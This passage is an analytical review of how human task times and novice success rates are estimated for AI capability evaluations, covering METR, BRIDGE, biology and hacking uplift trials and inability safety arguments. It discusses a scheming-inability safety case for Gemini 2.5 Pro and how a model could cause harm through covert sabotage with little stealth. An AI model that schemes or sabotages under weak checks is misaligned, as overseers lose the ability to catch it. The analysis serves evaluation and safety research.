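The most direct comparison of ratings with human times on AI evaluation tasks is also one of the smallest. Kwa and colleagues at METR wanted to calculate time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators had sorted 500 software repairs into four bands by estimated time. To check the bands, METR's contractors made seven attempts at six of the repairs.

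| Annotators' band | Time METR assumed | Time METR's contractors took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 to 3 hours on each of two repairs |
| Over 4 hours | 8 hours | |

METR set the assumed times itself, using the geometric mean of each band's limits, which implies a lower limit of one minute for the shortest band. For the longest band, which has no upper limit, METR chose 16 hours. Only three of the 500 repairs are in that band, so this choice makes little difference.

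The annotators put the two tested bands in the right order. Both repairs from the longer band took longer than any of the four from the shorter band, which would happen by chance one time in 15 if the labels were unrelated to repair time.

The estimated times were much less accurate for the short repairs. The contractors' geometric mean was 32.9 minutes, over eight times the 3.9 minutes METR assumed as the midpoint of the "under 15 minutes" band, and only one of the four repairs took less than 15 minutes. Part of that gap comes from the choice of midpoint. An annotator who picked "under 15 minutes" may have had 14 minutes in mind, and the contractors' mean was only 2.2 times the band's 15-minute limit.

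The four repair times also give only a rough estimate of the average, since they range from 8 to 84 minutes. If the logarithms of such times follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the typical time runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours. So 3.9 minutes is very probably too short for METR's contractors, but the typical repair in the band could still take them less than 15 minutes, as labeled.

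### Misjudgement or a different population

The annotators estimated how long a task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR's contractors were new to it. On METR's own software, its contractors had taken 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so unfamiliarity alone could explain an eightfold gap.

If unfamiliarity explains the gap, it would have to add a roughly fixed amount of time to each repair rather than multiply it, because the gap nearly vanished on the longer repairs. Those took the contractors 132 minutes on average, against an assumed 120. If unfamiliarity multiplied every time by eight, a two-hour repair would have taken 16 hours. If it added about half an hour to each repair, the short ones would take 34 minutes and the long ones 150, which is close to what METR saw. The repairs to METR's own software also fit this pattern.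 A contractor needed 81 minutes for a maintainer's 5-minute job and 113 minutes for a 20-minute job, so the ratio fell from 16 to 6 while the extra time rose only from 76 minutes to 93.

The annotators may also have underestimated the short repairs because of the curse of knowledge, since someone who knows which few lines have to change can overlook the time needed to find them. Random error would have a similar effect. If annotators guess too low on some repairs and too high on others, many of the repairs they underestimate will end up in the shortest band. Most of these will then take longer than their labels indicate, even if the guesses were right on average across all 500.

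To separate these explanations, METR would have to time engineers who had already spent a few hours in the code. If they finished the short repairs in a few minutes, the ratings were right for the people the annotators had in mind. METR's check shows only that the ratings don't hold for people without that preparation.

Models' results give some indirect evidence that the error shrinks as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues used the annotators' bands to calculate six models' horizons on SWE-bench Verified, and compared these with the same models' horizons on METR's own tasks.

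| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

A weak model's horizon depends mostly on short tasks. If the short repairs take people much longer than assumed, weak models will look worse on SWE-bench Verified than they should, and strong models will look about right. That is roughly the pattern in the table. Underestimating these times would also make progress look faster, and the horizon on SWE-bench Verified did double faster, about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

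The pattern may have other explanations. Developers may have trained their later models more heavily on this kind of repair. The two lowest horizons are also extrapolations, because METR assigned every repair a time of at least 3.9 minutes.

### Security tasks with both kinds of figure

Peters planned a follow-up to his study of hacking tasks that would replace his rough human times with expert estimates, add real software vulnerabilities to the contest challenges and run each model several times. This work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, whose 2026 study used 291 tasks. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that it is based on a study of ten professional security practitioners.

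The ten professionals seem to have done some of the tasks themselves. Lyptus Research's advertisement for paid participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, asked them for real time data on tasks matched to their skills. But 4o4-ai's second-hand summary, *Import AI 452*, describes the result as time estimates that the professionals calibrated, which suggests a mixture of measured and estimated times. Timing every task even once would have required about 29 tasks per person, some several hours long. The Decoder's account does not separate the timed tasks from the estimated ones or compare the two.

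Matching tasks to people's skills affects the reference population. A specialist in memory errors will usually finish a memory error task sooner than a security professional picked at random. If the study worked as the advertisement describes, the study's times are for people working within their speciality.

Lyptus's study gives a rough idea of how much a horizon can change when researchers redo the human times and the rest of the evaluation. Peters found a six-minute horizon for the best models of mid-2025, and Lyptus found about three hours for models released in early 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would roughly triple between the two generations of models, from six minutes to under twenty. The remaining factor of about ten must come from changes in the study, including new tasks,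 larger budgets for the models and new human times. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

AISI could compare ratings with measurements more easily than most evaluators, because it has timed experts on over a third of its narrow cyber suite, but it doesn't report estimates for those tasks. It could ask security experts who have never seen the tasks or the recorded times to estimate how long each one takes, which would take far less work than timing people on the rest of the suite. The result would apply best to shorter tasks, because most of AISI's human times come from those.

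### Developers' estimates of their own work

Many teams of professional programmers estimate how long a task will take and then record the actual time. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses 1,000 such records from open-source projects that track their work in JIRA. These are ordinary programming jobs, not evaluation tasks, but the sample is far larger than METR's, and the estimates and times are for people who already know the code.

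The developers' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the recorded times. If the logarithms of both follow a bell curve, a developer shown two random tasks would correctly pick the longer one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between the logarithms was higher, at 0.67, so the estimates account for about 45% of the variation in log time. Anthropic reports no level error for the developers.

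These results are modest, given that the estimators knew the software and had seen how long similar jobs took. Their estimates may even have influenced how long the work took, since someone who has promised to finish in four hours may stop polishing then. An expert who rates an unfamiliar hacking exercise for an unfamiliar population has none of these advantages.

But a correlation depends on how varied the tasks are as well as on how good the rater is. Let S be the spread of the true log times and e the spread of the rater's errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true times, the correlation between rated and true log times is

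S/√(S² + e²).

METR estimates that experts judge a task's length to within a factor of four 80% of the time, which corresponds to an e of about 1.08. A rater this accurate would achieve a correlation of 0.68 on tasks with a spread of 1, where 80% of the true times are within a factor of 3.6 of the median. The correlation would rise to 0.92 on tasks with a spread of 2.5, where 80% of the true times are within a factor of 25.

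Irregular's scores accounted for 83% of the variation in how many contest teams solved an exercise, but this doesn't necessarily mean Irregular judged difficulty better than the developers did. Contest organisers deliberately mix trivial exercises with nearly impossible ones, and almost anyone in the field can tell those apart. A high correlation on such a varied set is weak evidence that the rater can distinguish a four-hour task from an eight-hour one.

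### Language models as raters

Anthropic collected the JIRA records to test whether its own model, Claude, can estimate task times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the title and description of each task. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, close to the developers' 0.50, and it would pick the longer of two random tasks about 65% of the time. On log times, its correlation was 0.46, much lower than the developers' 0.67, and its estimates accounted for 21% of the variation.

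Claude consistently rated short tasks too long and long tasks too short, and it tended to overestimate overall. Some of this compression is sensible, because a rater who can't tell from a two-line description whether a job takes one hour or ten will make smaller errors on average by guessing something in between. But it also makes the longest tasks hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.

Showing Claude ten tasks with their true times did little to help. The correlation on log times rose from 0.46 to 0.48, while the rank correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

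Anthropic also tested whether Claude's estimates stayed consistent when the wording of the request changed, for example from "employee with appropriate skills" to "skilled professional". Claude rated 1,800 conversations with each version, and the log estimates from different versions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Claude's agreement with recorded times was only about half as strong. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake across prompts, just as experts with the same training can share one.

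Careful tuning may improve on this. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) reports a log correlation of 0.74 for a system that estimates how many hours of engineering work its AI programmer, Devin, has done in a session. Cognition sells Devin and benefits if the hours look large, and the correlation would be the same if every estimate were too high by the same factor.

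Measures of productivity already use estimated times. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) follows Anthropic in dividing an estimated time without AI by an estimated time with AI. If the estimates without AI are twice as long as they should be, the apparent time-savings ratio doubles.

Estimates from two newer models had similar errors. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 the descriptions of tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, along with reference examples of varying difficulty, and asked how many minutes an expert would need. On SWE-bench Verified, both models' estimates fell in such a narrow range that they barely distinguished the longer time bands. On Cybench, the estimates ranked the tasks reasonably well but were consistently longer than the recorded times.

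Liu and colleagues count this as overestimation, but the models' estimates of expert time may have been more accurate than the comparison suggests. Cybench records how long the first team to solve each task took, whereas the models were asked how long an expert would take, which may be several times longer.

### Inferring human time from models' results

Liu and colleagues' own method, BRIDGE, never looks at a task's description. It infers how long people would take from which models succeed.

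1. The researchers record whether each of many models solved each of many tasks. They had results for 51% of the possible pairs, many from public leaderboards.
2. They fit a version of item response theory in which a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)). The number a says how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones.
3. On METR's 170 tasks, which have human times, they fit a straight line between b and the logarithm of the time.
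4. They use that line to convert the difficulty of any other task into a human time.

Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about eleven and a half hours.

On METR's tasks, difficulty and log time have an R² of 0.81, but the tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, and such a wide range inflates the correlation. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, about a third of the times inferred from difficulty would still be wrong by more than a factor of four.

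The reported error on Cybench is much smaller. BRIDGE's predicted times were between half and twice the first-solve time for 92.3% of tasks, with an R² of 0.45. It is odd that the method did better on new tasks than on the ones that set its scale. Liu and colleagues had dropped every Cybench task that no model solved, which removed the tasks whose predictions were most likely to be badly wrong. The sample was also small, since Cybench had only 40 tasks before these were dropped. An R² of 0.45 is low when nearly all predictions are within a factor of two, so either the remaining tasks were fairly similar in length or the few misses were very large.

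The people being timed also differ. BRIDGE's estimates are calibrated to the times of METR's contractors, so they should reflect how long a skilled contractor takes working alone. But on Cybench, the estimates match the times of the fastest team in a contest. Unless METR's contractors are as fast as contest winners, BRIDGE's estimates for hacking tasks are too short for a skilled contractor.

Results on SWE-bench Verified raise the same doubt. BRIDGE's time estimates increased from each of the annotators' bands to the next, and they fitted the bands better than Gemini's or GPT-5.2's estimates did. Most of BRIDGE's estimates centred on 4 to 15 minutes, but METR's contractors needed 33 minutes on average when they attempted four repairs from the shortest band. BRIDGE's estimates therefore match the annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code, but not the times of the contractors,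 which BRIDGE uses as its reference. Four repairs are too few to show that BRIDGE is wrong. However, developers have tuned many AI systems specifically for SWE-bench, and if models are unusually good at such repairs, BRIDGE will underestimate how long the repairs take people.

The next table collects the comparisons. A blank means that the source reports no figure.

| Comparison | Sample | Reference population | Order agreement | Level error |
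| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, under 15 minutes | 4 tasks | Contractors new to the code | All shorter than the 1-to-4-hour tasks | About 8 times too short, using METR's midpoint |
| SWE-bench Verified, 1 to 4 hours | 2 tasks | Contractors new to the code | Both longer than the short tasks | About 1.1 times too short, using METR's midpoint |
| Lyptus's hacking tasks | 291 tasks, 10 professionals | Security professionals | | |
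| AISI's narrow cyber suite | Over a third of tasks timed | Cyber experts | | |
| Irregular's scores | 16 exercises | Contest teams | R² 0.83 with log number of solves | |
| Developers' estimates | 1,000 tasks | Developers who know the code | Rank correlation 0.50 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates | 1,000 tasks | Developers who know the code | Rank correlation 0.44 | Too long overall, by an unstated factor |
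| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on Cybench | Under 40 tasks | Fastest contest teams | Broadly right | Too long, by an unstated factor |
| BRIDGE on Cybench | Under 40 tasks | Fastest contest teams | R² 0.45 | 92.3% within a factor of 2 |

An inability argument depends most on level error, but the column for level error has the fewest entries. The only comparisons that give a numerical factor for expert ratings are based on six repairs. None of the reference populations consists of novices.

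### Why models' failures can't show that a task is hard for people

BRIDGE is useful for tracking progress across many sets of tasks. Liu and colleagues used it to estimate that time horizons double about every six months, close to METR's figure. The two estimates are not fully independent, because BRIDGE takes its units from METR's human completion times. But the models' results are partly new, so the agreement still gives some support to the trend.

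Inability arguments become circular when a task's difficulty rating comes from models' failures. In these arguments, a developer claims that because its model fails tasks of a certain difficulty, it can't carry out a harder attack. But each failure also raises the task's difficulty rating, so the claim partly restates the test results.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that refusals may have affected some of their Cybench results. Suppose ten hacking exercises take professionals about an hour each, but most models fail them because they refuse to write attack code. If the refusals raise the fitted difficulty by two units, BRIDGE will multiply the human time by 2.26² and report about five hours. A developer would then see a model failing five-hour exercises, which would seem unremarkable. If the developer knew that the measured time was one hour, it might ask why a model that manages three-hour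 tasks elsewhere fails these, and discover the refusals. By replacing independent human times with estimates, BRIDGE removes one of the few ways to notice that a test has failed to bring out a model's full ability.

The opposite error, underestimating how long a task takes people, is more dangerous. Models are trained on text about far more obscure software than any one person has read about. An exercise that depends on a forgotten file format might delay a novice for a week, while nearly every recent model identifies the format at once. Because models solve the exercise easily, BRIDGE would infer that it takes people little time. A developer might then dismiss the models' success on it, although a model would help a novice most with this kind of exercise.

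Difficulty is also hard to measure for tasks that no model solves, and an inability argument depends most on these tasks. In BRIDGE's formula, the probability that a model fails is 1 − σ(a(θ − b)), which approaches 1 as the difficulty b increases. When every model fails, a higher difficulty always fits the results at least as well as a lower one, so they give a rough minimum but no maximum. Only the researchers' prior assumptions keep the estimate from growing without limit. Liu and colleagues dropped such tasks from their Cybench analysis because the difficulty estimates would be unreliable.

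Leaving the tested model out of the calculation removes the most direct form of circularity, since its own failures no longer affect the measured difficulty. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between different models in which tasks they could complete. If the other models share the tested model's weaknesses, their failures will raise the measured difficulty in much the same way.

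Some of the weaknesses that models share are known, including trouble with features of "messy" real work, such as a changing environment or mistakes that nobody can undo. Kwa and colleagues had raters score METR's longer tasks on 16 of these features. Each extra feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the human time predicted. METR's tasks have 3.2 of the features on average and never more than 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. An attack on a live, defended network would probably also have many. A method that estimates human time from models' success rates, calibrated on METR's tidy tasks, could therefore overestimate how long such an attack takes people, who may cope better with the mess than models do.

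A developer can still use inferred times to fill gaps between tasks that people have done, as long as the timed tasks come from the same field and include some that the models fail. If every model fails an exercise, one professional who solves it in an hour shows that the fastest professional time is at most an hour, which more model failures could not establish.

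## What have trials with novices found on threat-relevant tasks?

Two randomised trials published in 2026 tested novices on tasks similar to those that worry developers, one in a biology laboratory and the other in hacking. In each trial, some participants worked with AI and others without it. The results without AI measure how difficult the tasks are for novices, and they remain valid as new models come out. Comparing the two groups shows how much one generation of models helped.

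### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and attempted five tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence that models the essential steps in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

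The researchers told participants what to achieve but gave them no protocols and no laboratory training except in safety. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. One group of 76 participants could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

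Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed the core sequence, as did 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike the results of METR's timed trials, these include everyone who gave up. Leaving out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions would raise the unaided rate only to 7.8%.

The 6.6% figure is for fairly capable novices. Most participants were undergraduates, nearly nine in ten studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, against a population average of 100. A random member of the public would probably do worse. But a determined attacker could study in the evenings, ask other people for help and continue for longer than eight weeks, none of which the trial allowed. The attacker would also have to obtain the materials and equipment, which the trial supplied.

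The success rates also depend on the standard the researchers set. On the second day, they lowered the standard for moving on from the compulsory warm-up, measuring small volumes of liquid, because so few people had passed it. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, they cut the standard for virus production to a fifth of the original because they had given participants only small amounts of one material. Even then, only 12% of the unaided group succeeded at virus production.

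### Expected and actual success rates

Hong and colleagues had to predict success rates before the trial to decide how many people to recruit. The table compares their assumptions with the results, using the rates by task from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | Without AI: assumed | Without AI: observed | With AI: assumed | With AI: observed |
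| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

For unaided novices, the assumed success rate was almost exactly right for growing cells but more than three times too high for the other two tasks, so no single correction factor would have fixed the predictions. The researchers also wrongly expected DNA assembly to be the easiest of the three. Hong and colleagues suggest that the work was considerably harder for novices than their expert consultation and pilot tests had indicated.

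They also write that success at growing cells was much higher than anticipated, but their calculation had assumed nearly the same success rate. They may mean that the result contradicted a widespread belief that this task is hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as recognising healthy cells by eye.

The pattern here is nearly the reverse of what the research on expertise seemed to suggest, which was that experts would underestimate the difficulty of tacit skills more than that of planning and looking things up. Novices picked up the tacit skills of growing cells fairly often, perhaps by watching demonstrations, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Far fewer managed DNA assembly, which depends more on planning and on choosing the right materials. The standard for that task was also strict, because participants had to make two separate products without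 errors. An expert may find each step routine and forget how many chances a beginner has to go wrong.

The figures for the whole sequence contain another useful lesson. If success on each task were independent, the assumed rates would give 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42 = 13%. Hong and colleagues got 18.8% because they assumed that people who could grow cells would also tend to be good at producing the virus. For two tasks with success rates a and b and a correlation of ρ, the chance that someone completes both is

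ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

With a correlation of 0.4, this gives 32% for the two tasks, and multiplying by 0.585 for DNA assembly gives 18.8%.

In the trial, success was even more concentrated in a few people. Nine unaided participants produced the virus, and they must have grown cells first, as the rules required. Five of the nine also assembled the DNA and so completed the sequence, whereas one or two would have done so if their chance of assembling it had been the average 18%. An evaluator who multiplies average success rates will therefore underestimate how many novices can complete a long task. The most capable novices matter most if a single attacker could do the damage.

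### What forecasters predicted

A separate survey tested more directly whether experts can predict how novices perform. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the completion rates for the core sequence before the results were known. The forecasters were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects).

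| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Unaided novices succeeded in 5 of 76 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 15%. The superforecasters' 8% and the overall median of 12% could therefore both be right, but the virologists' 30% is clearly too high. For novices with AI, the compatible range is about 2% to 13%, and every group's median forecast was above that range.

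The virologists knew the most about the work and overestimated novices the most, as the curse of knowledge predicts. But there were only 17 virologists, and the gap between their unaided forecasts and everyone else's was not statistically significant. Superforecasters also have more practice at expressing uncertain judgements as probabilities, which could explain their advantage even if the virologists understood novices just as well. A fairer test of the curse of knowledge would compare virologists who regularly teach beginners with virologists who don't.

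Forecasting an entire trial also differs from rating a task, because respondents had to allow for the time limit and dropouts as well as the difficulty of the biology. Still, these forecasts are some of the best available evidence on expert predictions of novice performance, because they were recorded before the outcome was known. In a METR (2026) post, a researcher who helped run the trial writes that novice ability had been a major point of disagreement beforehand and calls the registered predictions very useful.

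### A trial with three attack chains

The hacking trial, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, gives less detail. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. RAND divided participants into skill tiers and compared novices with more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity.

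The participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND reports that participants had eight hours.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, but these gains were generally not statistically significant. They are also a poor measure of how hard the chain is, because an 18-point gain could be a rise from 5% to 23% or from 60% to 78%. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed, with or without AI.

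The study's summary reports no forecasts of these completion rates and doesn't explain how RAND ranked the chains by difficulty. The poor results on the harder chains support that ranking if it was made before the trial, but not if RAND called those chains harder because people failed them.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster than those without it. Neither speedup is statistically significant. The novice speedup would also understate AI's benefit if AI helped slower novices finish challenges they would otherwise have given up on.

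Much of the benefit for novices came at the start of the chains. Aguirre and colleagues describe this benefit as "onboarding", some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This suggests that part of a task's difficulty for novices is getting started, which an expert rating the exploit itself could easily leave out.

The models' safeguards also affected the results for participants who used AI. Half of them had requests refused, and 40% of those needed at least three further attempts. The results may therefore understate how much an unrestricted model would help. The refusals do not affect the measured difficulty for unaided participants.

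### Floor effects

A trial has a floor effect when almost nobody succeeds at a task. The success rate can't fall below zero, so very hard tasks look the same as practically impossible ones.

Suppose 40 unaided novices attempt two hacking exercises and all of them fail both. An evaluator can then be 95% confident that the true success rate on each exercise is below about 7% (1 − 0.05^(1/40)). But one exercise might have a true rate of 2% and the other 1 in 50,000. All 40 novices would fail the first 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰) and the second almost always. The evaluator therefore has good evidence that both exercises are hard for novices, but no evidence about which is harder.

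A few successes aren't enough to rank tasks by difficulty. In Hong and colleagues' unaided group, 14 people assembled the DNA, 9 produced the virus and 5 completed a separate task, measuring an amount of genetic material. But participants could start the measuring task only in session 23 of 39, so they had much less time for it. Only the 42 people who had grown cells successfully could attempt virus production, and 21% of them succeeded, slightly more than the 18% who succeeded at DNA assembly. Those 42 were probably abler than average, so we can't tell from these percentages which of the two tasks is harder.

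Floor effects also limit time measurements. It took 45 days for half of the unaided group to grow cells successfully. The three other laboratory tasks after the warm-up have no median time because fewer than half the participants finished them.

A trial in which few participants succeed is also bad at detecting whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues calculate that theirs had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completing the core sequence, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

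More participants would help, but they would be expensive. An evaluator would need about 300 people working without AI to get 20 completions of the core sequence. The original trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Much of that cost is fixed, so a larger trial would cost less per person.

Recording partial progress is a remedy that requires fewer resources. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each participant got. The group with AI did better on 21 of the 22 steps. The researchers' statistical model gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further, depending on the task. These differences were not visible in the completion rates for the core sequence.

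Partial progress can distinguish two novices who both failed a task, but it is harder to use for ranking tasks by difficulty. A task with many easy early steps will show more progress than one that starts with its main obstacle, even if equally few people finish them. Evaluators could instead add easier versions of a task until some novices succeed, or also test more skilled people. Testing more skilled people wasn't enough in the hacking trial, because nearly all the technical participants also failed the harder chains.

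### The same hacking challenges with newer AI agents

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets its models run commands on a computer, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people intervened only minimally, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

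RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve challenges that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025. RAND infers this from runs by its own researchers and reports no new trial with novices. The inference is fairly strong because the agents needed so little help, but a novice could still fail to install the program or might not recognise that a process had stopped. RAND also saw one model use progress that another had left on a target system, which may have sped up at least one solution. None of the challenges had defenders trying to detect and stop the attack.

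The next table separates the three kinds of result. The figures for the harder chains include technical participants as well as novices.

| Task | People without AI | People with 2025 models | 2026 agents run by researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory core sequence | 6.6% completed it | 5.2% completed it | Not tested |
| RAND's harder attack chains | Almost nobody completed them | Almost nobody completed them | Solved, under an hour per challenge |

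Only the result for people using 2025 models has been overtaken. Nearly all unaided novices presumably still can't complete the harder chains, which makes the agents' success more worrying because it gives novices an ability they lacked. A developer who sets a pass mark from novice ability needs the result for unaided novices. Within months of the trial's end, it would have been a serious mistake to treat novices' failure even with AI as a lasting fact about the task.

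The floor effect made that mistake easier to make. Completion rates near zero could not show how close people using AI came to finishing the harder chains, or whether the participants or the models were the main obstacle. Agents later succeeded with almost no human guidance, which suggests that relying on a person to carry out a chatbot's advice may have been part of the problem, although the models had also improved.

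Laboratory work may change more slowly, because someone still has to handle the cells and liquids. After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the original trial, so they may have overcorrected.

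Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. Those non-experts were assessed on writing a plan, whereas Hong and colleagues' participants also had to carry out the work. Transformer also reports AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". Without a success rate, this doesn't indicate how hard the tasks are. The same statement would be true of the core sequence, which nine of the 153 novices completed.

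## How does an error in rated difficulty affect an inability argument?

When experts misjudge a task's difficulty, they can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on which task they misjudge and how the developer uses the rating. Here, underrating a task means rating it as easier than it is, and overrating it means rating it as harder. The table covers three common forms of inability argument.

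| The developer says the model is safe because | Errors that make it look too safe | Errors that make it look too dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It fails a proxy task that is no harder than the target task | Underrating the proxy or overrating the target | Overrating the proxy or underrating the target |
| It scores lower than unaided novices would | Underrating the test tasks | Overrating the test tasks |
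| Its time horizon is much shorter than the target task | Underrating the test tasks or overrating the target | Overrating the test tasks or underrating the target |

Rating the test tasks as easier than they are makes the model look too safe in all three forms of the inability argument. The curse of knowledge tends to produce this error.

### Failing a task that is supposed to be easier

Suppose experts rate a hacking exercise at 4 hours and the attack on the water company at 8 hours. The model fails the exercise, and the developer concludes that the model could not carry out the attack. The next table shows how different rating errors would affect that conclusion. All the numbers are invented.

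| Experts' error | True length of exercise | True length of attack | Does the failure still count against the attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 hours | 8 hours | Yes |
| Underrated the exercise 4 times | 16 hours | 8 hours | No |
| Underrated the attack 4 times | 4 hours | 32 hours | Yes, more than claimed |
| Underrated both 4 times | 16 hours | 32 hours | Yes, as claimed |
| Underrated the exercise 4 times and the attack 1.5 times | 16 hours | 12 hours | No |
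| Overrated the attack 4 times | 4 hours | 2 hours | No |

Only the relative error in the two difficulty ratings affects the argument. If experts underrate the proxy's difficulty by a factor of u and the target's by a factor of v, the true ratio of target difficulty to proxy difficulty is the rated ratio multiplied by v/u. The rated ratio here is 2, so the argument holds unless u is more than twice v.

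A published safety argument from Google DeepMind may have overrated how difficult it is for a model to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a model would need both some awareness of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. It argued that tests on proxy tasks showed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

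*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that so much stealth is needed. The reviewers cite two accidents in which ordinary checks failed to stop a disastrous software change. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

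Only the CrowdStrike accident exceeds the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion for severe financial harm. Neither accident involved sabotage, and a saboteur would still have to get access and avoid suspicion. But the accidents suggest that a saboteur might need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed. If so, a model could fail a test of elite human stealth and still be dangerous.

### A written test and a hands-on target

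Relative errors are harder to predict when the proxy and the target require different skills. Suppose the target is a laboratory procedure and the proxy is a written test about it. Experts expect 40% of unaided novices to pass the test and 30% to complete the procedure, so they consider the test slightly easier. They have underrated both tasks, but the true figures could be either of these:

- *The procedure is much harder than they thought.* In reality, 30% of novices would pass the test and 5% would complete the procedure. The test is easier by a wider margin than the experts believed, so a model's failure on it is more reassuring than claimed.
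- *The test is much harder than they thought.* In reality, 10% would pass the test and 25% would complete the procedure. The model has failed a task that is harder than the target, so its failure shows little.

The research on expertise seems to support the first case, but the evidence from the laboratory trial with novices is mixed. The researchers overestimated the novices' success at producing the virus but not at growing cells. An evaluator would need novices' results on both the test and the procedure to know which case applies.

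Even the first case is reassuring only if the model can't help with whatever makes the procedure hard. Perhaps most novices fail because they don't notice that their cells are contaminated. A model that fails a written test on obscure details might still recognise contamination in a photograph. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are, and a written test and a laboratory procedure are probably very dissimilar on any such measure.

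### A pass mark based on novices' scores

Some developers may argue that a model adds nothing to what a novice can already do. To test this, they could set the pass mark at the score novices would reach unaided and treat any model that scores lower as harmless.

Suppose experts estimate that novices would solve 16 of the forty hacking exercises (40%), but novices would actually solve only 4 (10%). The model solves 12 (30%). Because 12 is less than 16, the developer concludes that the model adds nothing to what novices can do, although it solves three times as many exercises as they would. The developer would make the same mistake with any model that scores between 10% and 40%.

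The opposite error would make the developer too cautious. If experts estimate 10% and the true figure is 40%, a model that scores 30% will look dangerous when it may add little. The developer might then delay a useful product or restrict it unnecessarily. This would be harmful, but probably much less so than helping someone attack a water supply.

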